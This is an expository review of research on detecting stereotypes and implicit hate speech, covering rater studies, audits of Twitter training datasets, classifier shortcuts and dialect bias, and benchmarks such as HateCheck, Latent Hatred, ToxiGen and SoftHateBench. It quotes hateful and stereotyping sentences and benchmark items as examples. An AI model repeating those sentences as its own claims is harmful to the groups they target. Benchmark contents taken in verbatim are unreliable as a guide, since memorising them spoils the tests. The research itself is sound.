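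Ratings depended little on which group the claim was about. The same statement scored 0.07 higher for Turks than for Muslims, which agrees with the finding that negative claims are offensive whoever they describe, though the two groups overlap heavily in Germany. Ratings depended much more on the respondent. About 60% of the variation came from some people rating everything higher than others did. Unlike Lommel and colleagues, who asked insiders, Fetz and Kroh excluded Muslims and people with a Turkish background from the analysis. Their results therefore show how outsiders judge these statements, and a platform's moderators will usually be outsiders.

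People outside a group seem especially slow to object to positive stereotypes about it. Kay, Day and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment by Mae and Carlston in which White participants, asked to look for prejudice, judged speakers who made negative comments about a group more prejudiced than speakers who made positive ones. Siy and Cheryan's participants, who belonged to the stereotyped groups, found plenty of prejudice in positive comments. If mostly outsiders label the training data, flattering stereotypes may well be labeled harmless.

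None of these studies compared a negative generic with the same claim plus "all", so we don't know whether the leniency towards bare generics extends to hostile ones. One result hints that it might be weaker for them. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) tested which quantifier a language model, Mistral-7B, treats as the closest match for a generic. It was most often "all" for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. If people read generics the same way, they would already take a negative stereotype to mean "all", and adding the word would change little. But this is quite uncertain, because a language model's probabilities are only indirect evidence about what readers understand.

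All of these ratings also concern single sentences that researchers wrote or edited. Lommel and colleagues defend this as the only way to vary one feature at a time, and the nine-row table would have been hard to produce any other way. But people read tweets in context. "Jews are successful" would probably strike them differently under a post about Nobel prizes than under a conspiracy theory about banks, and the share that raters called abusive could rise or fall with the thread. The ranking of the wordings seems more likely to carry over to Twitter than the percentages.

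### How the detectors scored

Lommel and colleagues ran existing detectors on the same sentences and trained several of their own. The scores below are macro-F1, from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Bare generic | "Some" | Average of nine wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 34.3 | 48.4 | 37.3 |
| Perspective API | 56.1 | 54.8 | 52.9 |
| Model trained on ToxiGen | 58.7 | 57.8 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4, asked plainly | 65.9 | 57.5 | 63.9 |
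| GPT-4, asked to be sensitive | 72.7 | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| Best trained combination | 78.3 | 62.0 | 70.2 |
| One human rater | 82.1 | 69.8 | 76.9 |

A keyword filter would perform about as well as the top row, because the sentences contain hardly anything for it to match. About half of the bare generics were abusive, so random guessing would score close to 50 on them, and Perspective API scored 56.1. The researchers used its identity attack score, which they considered the closest match to their sentences. A model trained on ToxiGen, a large collection of machine-written statements about identity groups made for training detectors of implicit hate, did only slightly better.

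On bare generics, GPT-4 scored almost seven points higher with the sensitive prompt than with the plain one. GPT-4 is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the result suggests that a model given a plain prompt flags too little and so misses abuse that members of the group notice, and this may still be true of newer models.

Asking GPT-4 "Is this a fact?" and treating "no" as a sign of abuse scored 72.0 on bare generics, and "Is this formal language?" scored 71.3. Surprisingly, both beat the plain question about offence, which gives some reason to doubt the test. Most of the harmless sentences came from encyclopedias and educational sites, so a detector could do well by recognising a textbook tone, although the researchers tried to even out the style. Relying on tone would probably fail on Twitter, where harmless generics are often as casual as offensive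 ones.

The best detector combined the two approaches. The researchers appended GPT-4's answers to five such questions to each sentence, then fine-tuned a transformer on sentences about the same group and tested it on topics it hadn't seen. Without GPT-4's answers, the transformer averaged 64.2 when trained on the same group and 58.6 when trained on the other four. On "some" sentences, the transformer trained on other groups got the same score as a detector that flags nothing, which suggests that it flagged none of them. The verdict often changed with the group, so it isn't surprising that training on four groups prepared the transformer poorly for a fifth.

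Lommel and colleagues calculated how well a detector could score using only the claim or only the wording. A classifier that judged every bare generic correctly and repeated that verdict for the other eight wordings would average 73.1, still below a single human rater. One that ignored the claim and gave each wording its usual verdict, labeling every sentence with "all" abusive and every sentence with "many" not abusive, would average 41.8. A good detector therefore needs to account for both the stereotype and the form of the sentence.

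The human score of 76.9 comes from comparing one randomly chosen rater's vote on each sentence with the majority vote of all five raters. Since that majority includes the rater's own vote, someone outside the panel would probably score lower. People also found "some", "many" and the named person harder than the bare generic, so the detectors have trouble with these wordings partly because the right answer is unclear.

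The gap on bare generics is harder to excuse, because one rater reached 82.1 on them while the ready-made classifiers stayed below 60. Fine-tuning the same transformer on ISHate, which merges seven earlier collections of implicit abuse, didn't close the gap, as the model reached only 60.7. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which non-negative stereotypes are rare and wordings like these appear only occasionally.

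## Audits of training data: what classifiers are taught to look for

The transformer trained on ISHate did poorly on bare generics, and Lommel and colleagues blamed its training data. Other researchers have examined the datasets themselves, including those used to train most published Twitter classifiers. Few tweets are abusive; Founta, Djouvas and colleagues put the share at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the kind of abuse. Labeling a random sample would mean paying people to read mostly tweets that aren't abusive, so researchers searched where they expected to find abuse. Classifiers trained on the results learn patterns that come from how the tweets were found.

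### How researchers collected the tweets

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, searched Twitter for 17 terms over two months. A couple were slurs, but most referred to a topic or a quarrel, such as "immigrant", "islam terrorism", "asian drive" and "MKR" (*My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets). The researchers labelled 16,914 of the 136,052 tweets they found, marking 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and the rest as neither, and an outside reviewer checked the labels. Their rules cover stereotypes fairly well, since a tweet counted as offensive if it "negatively stereotypes a minority", with or without a slur. A flattering stereotype would not meet that criterion.

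For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues started with a list of terms that internet users had submitted to the website Hatebase as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used these terms, and drew a random sample of 25,000 tweets containing a listed term from those users' 85.4 million tweets. At least three paid workers sorted each tweet into hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. Of the 24,802 tweets with a majority verdict, only 5% were hate speech and about three-quarters were offensive but not hateful. The list was crude enough to include "charlie" and "bird", but the sample still excluded any stereotype that contained no listed term, such as "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms".

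Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, came closest to a random sample. Over eleven days in 2017, they collected 32 million tweets from the 1% of traffic that Twitter streamed to outsiders, then discarded spam, retweets and anything not in English. They had five workers label each of 80,000 tweets as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. Seven-eighths of these tweets were chosen at random. The other eighth, the boosted part, had strongly negative sentiment and at least one word from two lists of offensive terms.

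The researchers pooled 10,000 random tweets with 10,000 boosted ones and found that almost half of the pool was labeled abusive or hateful. The random tweets contributed only about 4 percentage points of that, so about 8% of the random tweets and nearly 90% of the boosted ones had these labels. At those rates, the boosted tweets make up an eighth of the dataset but supply around 60% of its abusive and hateful tweets. Every boosted tweet contains an offensive word because the researchers required one.

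### How much of the abuse is stereotype without a slur

In a 2021 audit, Wiegand and colleagues checked the abusive posts in eight English datasets against their lexicon of abusive words. At least one such word appeared in 44.4% of the abusive posts in Waseem and Hovy's dataset and 75.9% of those in Founta's. The audit left out Davidson's dataset because it was designed to distinguish uses of offensive words, not to detect abuse.

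The figures differ so much partly because the researchers collected the tweets differently, so neither shows how common slurs are in abuse on Twitter as a whole. Samples drawn more randomly generally contain more explicit abuse. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that most abuse on social media may be explicit, or that raters may notice explicit abuse more easily. If raters overlook abuse without slurs, those posts enter the training data as examples of harmless language, and more labelling of the same kind would add more of these errors.

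The researchers also sorted by type the 2,500 abusive posts they had read, which came from five datasets and contained no words from the lexicon. They separated claims that a group commits crimes or other wrongs ("depictions of perpetrators") from other stereotypes. The table gives percentages for the two tweet datasets and the average for all five.

| Type of post | Waseem and Hovy | OffensEval | Average of five sets |
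|---|---|---|---|
| Group as perpetrator | 22.0 | 15.2 | 15.0 |
| Other stereotype | 12.2 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| Other implicit abuse, such as jokes | 20.2 | 13.2 | 34.2 |
| Reason for the label unclear | 37.8 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Abusive word missing from the lexicon | 7.8 | 34.4 | 14.5 |

The large "unclear" row includes very short posts such as "Why so", which probably depended on an image or link that the dataset doesn't contain.

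From these percentages we can roughly estimate how much of the abuse consists of stereotypes that a keyword filter would miss. In Waseem and Hovy's set, 55.6% of abusive posts have no word from the lexicon, and 34.2% of those are stereotypes or depictions of perpetrators, which comes to 19% of all abusive posts. For OffensEval, a set of tweets from a research competition, the same calculation gives 13.5%. Nobody sorted Founta's posts this way, but if they divide like the average, the figure would be about 7%. Not all of these posts are generics, since some stereotypes come as commands or anecdotes. Even so, stereotypes without slurs seem to make up a substantial minority of labelled abuse.

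### Learning that abuse needs a slur

Tweets without an abusive word are rarely abusive in Founta's dataset, so training a classifier on it favors passing them. In the version that Wiegand and colleagues used, 14.1% of tweets are abusive and 24.1% of those contain no word from the lexicon of abusive words, so abusive tweets without such a word make up 3.4% of the dataset. If 5% of the harmless tweets contain an abusive word, harmless tweets without one make up 81.6% of the dataset, and the chance that a tweet without an abusive word is abusive is 3.4/(3.4 + 81.6), or 4%. Assuming zero or 10% instead of 5% gives nearly the same result.

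A classifier that flags none of these tweets is therefore right 24 times out of 25. For it to flag a generic, the other words would have to raise the odds, which start at 1 to 24, above even. In a word-count model, they would have to add about 3.2 (ln 24) to the sum. A slur can easily add that much, but a word like "fabricate" can't, because it mostly appears in harmless tweets.

Davidson and colleagues' own classifier, a logistic regression, had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. The hateful tweets it classified as neither hateful nor offensive tended to contain no slurs or curse words. One said that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had the right to be alive in the United States and called other people "filth". The researchers concluded that the field needed hateful training examples that do not contain particular keywords.

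### Learning that naming a group is abuse

Sampling by topic or by source can teach the opposite lesson. Social Bias Frames is a corpus of 45,318 posts in which annotators spelled out what each post implies. It combines existing Twitter datasets with posts from the white-supremacist site Stormfront and from Reddit forums for abusive jokes. People there mention minorities mostly to attack them. Wiegand and colleagues counted how many posts mentioning each group are abusive.

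| Word in the post | Share abusive | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| woman | 67.3% | 0.7 |
| gay | 75.2% | 1.1 |
| black | 87.2% | 1.9 |
| muslim | 87.8% | 2.0 |
| jew | 93.8% | 2.7 |

The last column converts each share *p* into ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the inverse of the formula that turns a word-count model's sum into a probability. For "muslim" this is ln(0.878/0.122), or about 2.0. If a model's only input were whether a post contains "muslim", training would push its sum for posts with that word to about 2.0. A real model spreads some of that weight over other words that tend to appear in the same posts, so its weight for "muslim" will differ.

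Such a model, like the invented classifier that gave "Muslims" a weight of 2.5, would probably flag harmless sentences that name the group, such as the audit's "Muslims groan under the recession". It would also flag the abusive sentence "Jews have undue influence", but because of the word "Jews". Researchers who test the model on other posts from the same corpus would count that flag as a success.

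Deleting the names of groups doesn't solve the problem, since a classifier can still infer the missing group from a word such as "ISIS". A classifier can also do well by recognising the format of a joke, since over 80% of the jokes in the corpus that follow a question-and-answer pattern are abusive.

Words unrelated to identity can mislead a classifier in the same way. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, listed the words most strongly associated with abuse in two Twitter datasets. In Founta's, nearly all of the top ten were swear words or slurs. In Waseem and Hovy's, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because many of its sexist tweets complain about women commentating on football. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on that dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged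 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive.

They also found that a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets, so a classifier could score well by learning one person's style. These shortcuts stop working in a cross-dataset test, where the tweets are collected separately from the training data. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets had a macro-F1 of 80.5 on that dataset and 60.9 on Founta's. Over half of the abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset contain no listed word, so the classifier had seemed able to detect implicit abuse, but its lower score on Founta's tweets suggests that it had learned rather little about it.

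### Repairing the bias against identity terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, an early study of this problem by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017), reports that a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" must have been. The same calculation for "muslim" gives about 19%, compared with 87.8% in Social Bias Frames. Wikipedia's editors and Stormfront's members are very different people, so a classifier trained on whichever posts are easiest to collect can learn very different weights for the same word.

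To correct the imbalance, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, enough to bring the share of toxic examples for each term into line with the rest of the data. They tested the result on 77,000 examples, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into template sentences. Their measure of how unevenly false positives were spread across the terms fell 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, and the classifier did about as well on ordinary comments as before. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages didn't reduce the unevenness.

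Adding harmless sentences is a good way to stop a classifier from flagging people who mention being gay, but it does little to help it detect stereotypes. The toxic templates printed in the paper use openly hostile words such as "hate" and "gross". A classifier that no longer treats "Muslims" as evidence of abuse needs other evidence to flag a stereotype about Muslims, and the harmless sentences don't provide it. Adding them might even lower recall on generics, if the classifier had been catching those only because they name a group.

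Both errors still occurred in commercial services in 2025. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of moderation services that websites can connect to, found that they relied too heavily on identity terms. They over-flagged posts that contained those terms and had great difficulty with hate that was implicit or that named the group in an unfamiliar way. Perspective API and Microsoft's service did worst on implicit hate. Among the missed posts they examined, the researchers attributed about 20% of the misses to implicit hate and about 10% to positive words, which are common in flattering stereotypes.

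### Dialect

Reliance on surface words also harms people who use words from the lists without hostility. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a program to estimate from a tweet's vocabulary whether it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, or in the English typical of white users. Tweets that more closely resembled African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in Davidson's data (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in Founta's (0.35).

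Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. Each percentage below is the share of tweets outside a class that the classifier wrongly assigned to that class.

| Wrongly classified as | Training data | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Davidson | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Abusive | Founta | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Neither hateful nor offensive | Davidson | 1.1% | 7.9% |
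| Normal | Founta | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The top two rows deservedly drew most of the attention, since a classifier that wrongly flags nearly half of one group's inoffensive tweets is unusable. But the bottom rows matter for stereotypes, because the classifiers were much more likely to miss abuse in white-aligned English, and they are likely to miss a hostile generic in tidy standard English too. The 30.5% overstates how much abuse they missed, because it includes spam classified as normal.

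Some of the correlation may come from the method, because the program infers dialect from vocabulary and some words on hate lists are also everyday words in African American English. Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, which avoids this problem. Tweets by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to be classified as offensive.

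The labels were part of the cause. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, some raters were told which dialect a tweet was probably in, or were asked to consider the author's likely race. These raters gave tweets in African American English an average score of 0.44 on a scale from 0 (could not offend anyone) to 1 (could offend someone), compared with 0.55 from raters who got no such prompt. All of these figures describe classifiers and raters from 2019, so they are not error rates for current systems.

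### What labellers bring with them

To label a generic stereotype, a rater often has to know that it exists. A rater can look up a swear word, but one who has never come across the old accusation about Jews and finance may see nothing wrong with "Jews work in finances". Of the people who labelled the tweets in Founta's dataset, 48% came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States.

Raters who do know the stereotype may believe it. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked American adults to rate a typical member of each of eight groups for warmth and competence. The 857 participants who passed the attention checks then judged 56 posts, seven about each group, from Gab, a social network with a higher share of abuse than Twitter. The researchers had chosen posts that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

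For each extra point of competence that participants attributed to a group on an eight-point scale, they applied 3% more hate speech labels to posts about that group, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants fell by about a quarter. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would mean about 23% more labels. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. The effect of competence is modest, but it is worrying for generics, many of which say that a group is bad at something, because someone who already thinks so may read the sentence as an observation.

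The researchers also looked for stereotypes in classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on random portions of 27,665 Gab posts and tested it on the rest. This time they measured stereotypes by how closely a group's name is associated with words for warmth and competence in Wikipedia text. The classifiers made more false positives and false negatives on posts that mentioned groups with low scores. Each additional unit of competence went with 20.3% fewer false positives and 9.8% fewer false negatives.

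The journal version, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), still concludes that annotators' stereotypes end up in the classifier. But the evidence linking annotators' beliefs to the classifier is incomplete. Trained research assistants labelled the Gab posts, nobody measured their beliefs, and BERT could have absorbed the same associations from the ordinary text it was trained on before fine-tuning. The classifier also performed poorly, with an average F1 of 48%. The experiment with the 857 adults is better evidence that beliefs affect labels than the BERT experiment is that labels pass those beliefs on to a classifier.

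Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers more directly in *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection*, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the group. In one example, the classifier flagged a warning that "you might be robbed" in a Canadian neighbourhood but not the same warning about a Mexican one. They count any difference within a pair as bias. This seems too strict, because Lommel's raters often changed their verdict on a non-negative generic when the group changed, and a good classifier should do the same. In the robbery example, however, the classifier flagged the wrong sentence, since the one about the Mexican neighbourhood repeats a familiar stereotype.

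### Quoting a stereotype to attack it

People also repeat stereotypes to object to them. Wiegand and colleagues took 50 random tweets containing the claim "homosexuality is unnatural" and found that 38 of them (76%) only reported the claim and clearly opposed it. A filter for that phrase would have a precision of 24% at best. The sample is small, so the true share for this phrase could be from about 63% to 86%. Other stereotypes may be quoted in opposition less often.

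If labellers judge each tweet as a whole, as they should, they will put most tweets containing this claim in the harmless class. A classifier trained on those labels will learn to treat tweets with these words as probably acceptable, and may then pass the tweets that assert the claim in earnest. Labellers also make the reverse mistake of marking harmless tweets as hateful. Davidson and colleagues found that a tweet asking why nobody was boycotting the "racist" team name "redskins" had been labelled as hate speech. They suspected that labellers had skimmed it and reacted to the word.

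Wiegand and colleagues suggest cutting the abusive clause out of its tweet and training on the clause alone. From "The Texas GOP thinks that gay people need a cure", the classifier would see only "gay people need a cure", labelled as abuse. They expect such clauses to become an important source of examples, because platforms remove many tweets that make the same claims directly. This should help a classifier recognise the stereotype, but the classifier would also flag the 38 people who were arguing against one, unless a separate step works out whether the author of a tweet agrees with the claim in it.

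## Benchmark tests: detectors on hateful text without slurs

The audits suggest that a classifier trained on the usual Twitter datasets will miss abuse that contains no listed word and flag harmless posts that name a group. Researchers check for both errors with benchmarks, fixed collections of labelled texts used to compare detectors.

*Hidden behind the obvious* fine-tuned BERT on three Twitter datasets, Davidson's, Founta's and AbuseEval (14,100 expert-labeled tweets), and evaluated it separately on tweets with and without a keyword from two lists of slurs and profanity. On all three datasets, BERT tended to classify abusive tweets without a keyword as normal. It also flagged some harmless tweets that contained a keyword, but less often.

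Only 22 of the 1,430 hateful tweets in Davidson's dataset lacked a keyword, so BERT had almost no examples of hate without keywords to learn from. In Founta's dataset, 46% of the hateful tweets lacked a keyword, compared with 12.5% of the merely offensive ones. Hate seems to depend on bad language much less than rudeness does, so a classifier that catches rude tweets well can still miss many hateful ones.

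Average scores can hide this weakness. The AbuseEval classifier had a lower macro-F1 on Davidson's dataset than the classifier trained on Founta's tweets, and a lower macro-F1 on Founta's dataset than the classifier trained on Davidson's. Yet the researchers concluded that AbuseEval was overall the better training set for detecting abuse without keywords. Davidson's and Founta's datasets are full of slurs and swear words, so tweets containing them dominate the average.

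### HateCheck: one kind of sentence at a time

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to test detectors on each kind of hateful sentence separately. They reviewed earlier error analyses and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short texts of 29 types, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. Most of the texts come from templates filled with the names of seven groups. They tested two BERT classifiers and two commercial moderation services, Perspective API and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of texts that each detector flagged as hateful.

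| Type of text | BERT, Davidson's tweets | BERT, Founta's tweets | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Hateful: very negative adjective | 88.6 | 84.3 | 95.7 | 0.0 |
| Hateful: implicit derogation | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless: neutral mention of a group | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Harmless: praise for a group | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
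| Harmless: hate quoted to denounce it | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |

The BERT classifier trained on Davidson's tweets flagged 71% of sentences containing implicit derogation, such as the claim that a group belongs in a zoo. But it also flagged 79% of neutral sentences such as "I live with two Muslims", probably because it was reacting to the name of the group, as expected from the audits. Perspective API did much better, flagging 85% of the derogatory sentences and 16% of the neutral ones, although it also flagged nearly half of the sentences that praise a group. SiftNinja worked almost like a keyword filter, flagging half of the slurs and none of the derogation in plain words.

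The other three detectors missed more of the slurs than of the implicit derogation. The BERT classifiers may have done so because the researchers trained them to treat tweets labelled merely offensive as harmless, and many of those tweets contain slurs.

HateCheck is a weak test of stereotypes because its templates have to work for all seven groups. Saying that a group belongs in a zoo insults any group, but "can't drive in the rain" is a familiar stereotype only about some. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding hate specific to particular groups, such as misogynistic tropes. Their benchmark also treats sentences of the form "[group] are great" as harmless. That is reasonable for vague praise, but a detector could classify all of these sentences correctly and still miss the flattering stereotypes that Lommel's raters objected to.

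### Latent Hatred: tweets from hate groups

A year later, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) published *Latent Hatred*, a benchmark of real tweets. They collected 4.7 million tweets that prominent American hate groups had posted or shared between 2015 and 2017, kept those with words typical of each group's ideology, and removed those with listed slurs or swear words. Paid workers labelled a sample as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. Such workers agreed less than 30% of the time when sorting implicit hate into finer categories, so trained research assistants did that part. The corpus has 22,584 tweets, of which 6,346 are implicit hate.

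One of the six categories, "stereotypes and misinformation", has 1,133 tweets. It covers tweets that associate a group with negative attributes such as crime or terrorism, as well as Holocaust denial. It therefore leaves out flattering stereotypes and includes some tweets that aren't stereotypes in the ordinary sense.

Perspective API caught 61.3% of the implicit hate, and half of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. Its accuracy was 63.7%, about the same as a detector that flagged nothing would have had, since the published scores imply that about 36% of the test tweets were hateful. HateSonar, a ready-made version of Davidson's classifier, had an accuracy of 54.6%. But the comparison is unfair to HateSonar, because the researchers had used it to remove offensive tweets before labelling, which excluded some of the tweets it can detect.

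Even a BERT classifier trained on this corpus missed 23.3% of the stereotypes. It missed 36.3% of the tweets that incite violence or glorify hate groups, 29.6% of those that portray white people as victims, 12.3% of claims of inferiority, 9.3% of ironic tweets and 5.5% of threats. The last three figures may be too low because the researchers had too few examples of these categories and added posts from elsewhere, which they thought might be easier to recognise. The stereotype figure is more reliable because nearly all the stereotypes came from the original sample.

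The classifier also wrongly flagged many tweets that contained words such as "Jew" or "Black", mostly as stereotypes. It therefore probably caught some real stereotypes only because they contained such words, like the classifier that reacted to any mention of Muslims.

### ToxiGen: statements written by a language model

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) contains 274,186 sentences about 13 minority groups, generated by GPT-3, an early large language model. About half of the sentences on each group are toxic and the rest are harmless, so a detector can't tell them apart by the group's name. About 98% of the sentences contain no slur or swear word.

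The ToxiGen paper scored two existing classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On a test set of 792 sentences that people had rated, both classifiers reached only 0.57. Part of the ToxiGen dataset was generated to fool one of them, which may have lowered that classifier's score. But on the tweets in Latent Hatred, which nobody wrote to fool a classifier, the two did hardly better, with 0.60 and 0.57.

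These scores cover the whole test set, so they don't separate stereotypes from other kinds of toxicity. The raters found that the most common framing questioned a group's morality, which suggests that ToxiGen contains many sentences like the "perpetrator" posts in the audits.

Outside ToxiGen's test set, the labels record what the researchers asked GPT-3 to write. In a check of 62 prompts for toxic text, raters judged only 67.7% of the sentences produced by the ordinary method to be toxic, and 40.3% of those produced by the method designed to fool a classifier. This mismatch may be one reason the model trained on ToxiGen did only slightly better than Perspective API on Lommel's flattering stereotypes.

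### SoftHateBench: the same view as a calm argument

A hostile post can also avoid insults and argue that a group threatens public safety or tradition, leaving readers to conclude that the group should be kept out. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) calls this "soft" hate. Its dataset starts from 4,745 openly hostile posts about 28 groups, taken from existing datasets. A language model restated the view in each post as a calm argument, and people checked the results. One original post talks of setting fire to a woman's headscarf. The soft version says that public institutions often ban religious clothing and that secular states have rejected the headscarves Muslim women wear.

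Each argument also has two vaguer versions, one that refers to the group indirectly and one that reads like a casual post that denies any hostility. The table shows the percentage of items that each detector recognised as hateful.

| Detector | Original post | Calm argument | Group not named | Hostility denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (better of two versions) | 77.9 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 17.0 |
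| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| Average of all 12 detectors | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

HateBERT and HateRoBERTa are fine-tuned classifiers of the kind that most Twitter research has used. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard are safety models, which are small language models trained to flag harmful content. This training didn't give them an obvious advantage, since the general-purpose Gemma 3 did better than ShieldGemma on every version. Qwen3Guard recognised more hate when the text didn't name the group than when it did, which is hard to explain.

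The way the researchers selected items probably exaggerated the drop from the first column to the second. They kept an original post only if more than seven of eleven detectors flagged it, and they then tested several of those same detectors. They also discarded soft versions that two other classifiers flagged as hateful. Fine-tuned classifiers tend to rely on similar cues, so this filter probably removed many of the soft items that HateBERT and HateRoBERTa would have caught.

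It is also debatable how many of the misses are mistakes. Three trained annotators looked at 500 sets of soft items, and a majority could infer a hostile view in 85% of the calm arguments but only 64% of the posts that deny hostility. A detector that agreed with the annotators would therefore score about 85% and 64%, not 100%. GPT-5 mini comes fairly close to those scores, but the average detector falls far below them. The headscarf example is even harder to judge, because a moderator could fairly treat it as a statement about public policy, and removing every such statement would suppress a lot of legitimate debate.

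Su and colleagues built each argument around an unstated premise, for example that the group harms the community. That premise is a negative generic. In one experiment, they added the premises to the posts that deny hostility, and the share that Qwen3, another small language model, recognised as hateful rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that models fail because they don't work out the missing step. A simpler possibility is that the models flagged the premise itself, which is openly hostile. If so, even a small language model can recognise a crudely negative generic when it is stated, and has trouble mainly when it is implied.

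The results also vary by group and are poor for women. The three safety models recognised only 40 to 45% of the original hostile posts about women, compared with 78 to 92% of those about gay people. In HateCheck, the BERT classifier trained on Davidson's tweets was right on 35% of the template sentences about women and about 70% for every other group. According to *Hidden behind the obvious*, a possible cause is that the people who labelled Davidson's tweets tended to treat racism and homophobia as hate speech but sexism as merely offensive. GPT-5 mini had less of this problem, recognising 92.0% of the original posts about women and 78.3% of the calm arguments.

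### Newer models on older benchmarks

Su and colleagues also tested three language models on HateCheck, Latent Hatred and a version of SoftHateBench that included harmless counterparts, which use the same kind of argument to reach a friendly conclusion. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | HateCheck | Latent Hatred | SoftHateBench with harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 95.1 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
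| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.6 | 76.3 | 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 92.8 | 76.6 | 55.1 |

GPT-5 mini was not trained on Latent Hatred, but it was more accurate on that dataset than the best BERT classifier ElSherief and colleagues trained on it (78.3%), and 17 points more accurate than Perspective (63.7%). The test tweets may not have been exactly the same, but the gap over Perspective is too large for that to matter much. On a balanced sample of SoftHateBench, people agreed with the labels 85.7% of the time, about 13 points more often than GPT-5 mini did.

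GPT-5 mini is no longer a current model. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, October 2026) includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol in its comparison. The paper focuses on structured decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and are cheaper to run than a general language model. It tests six of them on four datasets without extra training. The table gives macro-F1 from 0 to 100 for the two OpenAI models and two of the decision models.

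| Model | HateCheck | Dynamic | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.6 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.4 | 85.8 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| Jev | 96.0 | 82.6 | 73.8 | 69.1 |
| Decider | 73.0 | 58.6 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

HateCheck is close to solved. In Dynamic, people wrote texts meant to fool classifiers, and GPT-6 Sol does well on those too. The two datasets on the right consist of real social media posts, including tweets, and the OpenAI models do much worse on them.

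That doesn't necessarily mean the models understand real posts less well. Röttger and colleagues wrote sentences with clear answers and discarded any on which their annotators disagreed. Real posts are often ambiguous, and their labels depend on each dataset's definition of hate. HateXplain, for instance, has a separate class for offensive posts, which the researchers counted as not hateful. GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of those posts as hate when it had to choose among three classes. Giving a model the dataset's definition didn't reliably help. It significantly raised macro-F1 in eight of 28 comparisons and lowered it in eight, and in one case it changed 28% of the model's decisions.

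Fine-tuned classifiers did far worse than language models on datasets they weren't trained on. One that the researchers trained on Measuring Hate Speech had a macro-F1 of 27.3 on HateCheck, where a detector that flagged nothing would have scored about 24. Platforms that have to check every post may still have reasons to use cheaper systems, since GPT-6 Sol cost $1.18 per 1,000 texts in this test and Jev cost about three cents.

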